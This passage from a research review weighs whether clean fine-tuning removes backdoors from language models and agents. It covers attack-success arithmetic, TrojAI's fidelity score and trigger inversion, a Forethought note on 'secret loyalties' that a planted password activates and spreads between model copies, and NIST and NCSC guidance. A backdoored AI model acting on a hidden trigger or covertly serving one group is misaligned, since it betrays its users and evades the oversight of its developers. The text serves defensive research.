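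None of the experiments that planted backdoors has the right starting point for this threat. The baseline model in Tice and colleagues' study comes closer, because it still chose the misaligned option about a third of the time after SFT and DPO, and nobody had planted that tendency. However, the tendency wasn't tied to any particular trigger.

Removal results are also a poor guide to real threats because any bad behaviour in a finished model, whether or not an attacker caused it, has already survived the developer's training. Even if that training removed most such behaviour, it failed to remove what is left, so more of the same training may not help.

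### What a 2% attack success rate means

Suppose clean training lowers the attack success rate to 2%. If an attacker gets 32 attempts and each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.98^{32}\approx 48\%$$

With 149 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 95%. To keep that chance below 1% over 32 attempts, a defender would have to lower the attack success rate to about 0.03%, far less than a test with 100 triggered inputs can measure.

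After clean SFT, the 7B coding agent had an ASR of 2% (2 of 100 sessions) when the trigger came at the first eligible point in a session. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts could be anywhere from about 7% to 90%.

The calculation fails if the successes are confined to a few contexts. Let $p_c$ be the success rate in context $c$, meaning everything in the input apart from the trigger. If the attacker makes all $n$ attempts in one context drawn at random, the chance of at least one success is

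$$P_n=\mathbb{E}_c\big[1-(1-p_c)^n\big]$$

This is never higher than the figure from the simple formula, and it can be much lower. The three invented backdoors below all have an average ASR of 2%.

| Where the backdoor works | One attempt | 32 attempts in the same context |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time in every context | 2% | 48% |
| 20% of the time in a tenth of contexts | 2% | 10% |
| Always, in one context out of 50 | 2% | 2% |

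In the last row, repeating the attempt doesn't help because the first attempt already shows whether the context is vulnerable. The rare string in Hu and colleagues' largest command-line agents falls between these extremes, because 32 attempts at the same prompt succeeded much less often than the simple formula predicts.

An attacker may be able to try many contexts, for example by putting a trigger on a popular web page that many agents doing different jobs read. If each of 32 agents meets the trigger in a new, randomly drawn context, the chance of at least one success is again 48%, even for the backdoor in the last row. An attacker who knows which contexts are vulnerable can succeed at the first attempt. A supplier might find these contexts by training a copy of the model in roughly the way the customer would.

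TrojAI's main score for repairs shows how easy it is to overlook this risk. The score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the ASR that a repair eliminates by the share of clean accuracy it keeps:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that lowers the ASR from 100% to 2% without any loss of accuracy scores 0.98 out of 1. Despite this excellent score, an attacker with 32 independent attempts would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues point out that a low ASR can be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the trigger appears many times.

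### Repairing a model without knowing the trigger

All of these calculations start from an ASR, which a real defender usually can't measure, because constructing the test inputs requires the trigger.

Guessing the trigger doesn't help much. If it is three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ possibilities. Testing each one once, at a million tests a second, would take about 32 years and would usually miss a backdoor that works only 2% of the time. The trigger may also be a topic or a situation, and then there is no fixed list to go through.

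Defenders can also work backwards from the model to find an input that produces suspicious behaviour. This method, which TrojAI calls trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful detection method in the programme's competitions. A defender who finds a trigger can measure its ASR, but finding none doesn't show that the model is clean, because the search may have failed. Trigger inversion generally assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it works less well when several triggers lead to the same behaviour. The programme's other main method, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model, becomes much less effective as models grow.

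In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors gave every backdoored model in the test set a higher score than every clean one. But the triggers and target behaviours in that round were fixed strings, and each trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models whose triggers all had rates below 95%, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In another round, with models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors reduced detection only slightly.

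Clean training that only partly repairs a model might make its backdoor harder to find. The results only suggest this possibility, because the weak backdoors in these tests had not been through clean training.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved. Existing repairs can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that the model is clean. They also question repairs that need examples of the attack, since attackers don't normally disclose their triggers. One of the programme's best repairs for image classifiers learned from 288 networks, half backdoored. The programme barely covered models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models or agents. Its researchers are more pessimistic about today's large language models than about the models they tested.

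*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, treats removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger as an open research question. The author is concerned with secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves one person or group, and thinks these could become catastrophic once AI can do AI research as well as human experts. In one scenario, an insider puts a password that activates the loyalty into a company's code or the model's instructions, and each copy of the model that sees the password passes it on to others. A single success could then be enough, so even a very low attack success rate is dangerous.

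The note sorts research by the security that a company has in place:

- **Plan A.** The company audits its models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data.
- **Plan B.** The company does the same but doesn't track the training data.
- **Plan C.** The company only audits its models. The author suspects that leading AI companies are in this position now.

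The author would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Under Plan C, an attacker can substitute a disloyal model, so no training method would help.

One question for Plan B is whether a defender who trains last can remove a loyalty without knowing its password. The note suggests training on clean data with some form of regularisation, or planting ten other passwords and training them all out in the hope that the unknown one goes too. The defender can measure the ASR for the ten passwords but not for the attacker's. The image experiments give some reason for doubt. Repairs with a reconstructed trigger lasted less well than repairs with the real one, and an unrelated password may resemble the attacker's even less. The author expects Plan B to be inadequate in the end and favours tracking the data.

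### What official guidance recommends

NIST's guidance gives clean fine-tuning a small role, listing it with pruning and retraining as a way to repair a model once someone has detected a backdoor. It adds that researchers designed most such defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. For generative AI, NIST warns that backdoors can persist through a customer's fine-tuning and safety training. It recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm from malicious outputs.

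The joint guidance of March 2026 is more positive. NCSC New Zealand lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as effective techniques that can reduce some poisoning attacks if an organisation applies them before using a model, though often with some loss of performance. But its stated reason is that changing the weights can break up malware hidden in them. Small changes may ruin such malware because it has to be reassembled from the weights before it can run, whereas many of the experiments found that a backdoor can keep working after the weights have changed a good deal. The guidance doesn't specify how much fine-tuning is enough or how an organisation would check.

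In a January draft outline, NIST (2026) proposes security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, such as models that screen job applicants. The examples include restricted access, testing and continuous monitoring, but not clean fine-tuning. NIST describes the list as incomplete and plans to finish the series, including volumes on generative AI and agents, in 2027. Restricted access would help even if a backdoor survives all later training. For example, an agent without permission to run downloaded scripts can't carry out the attack that Hu and colleagues planted, however high its ASR.
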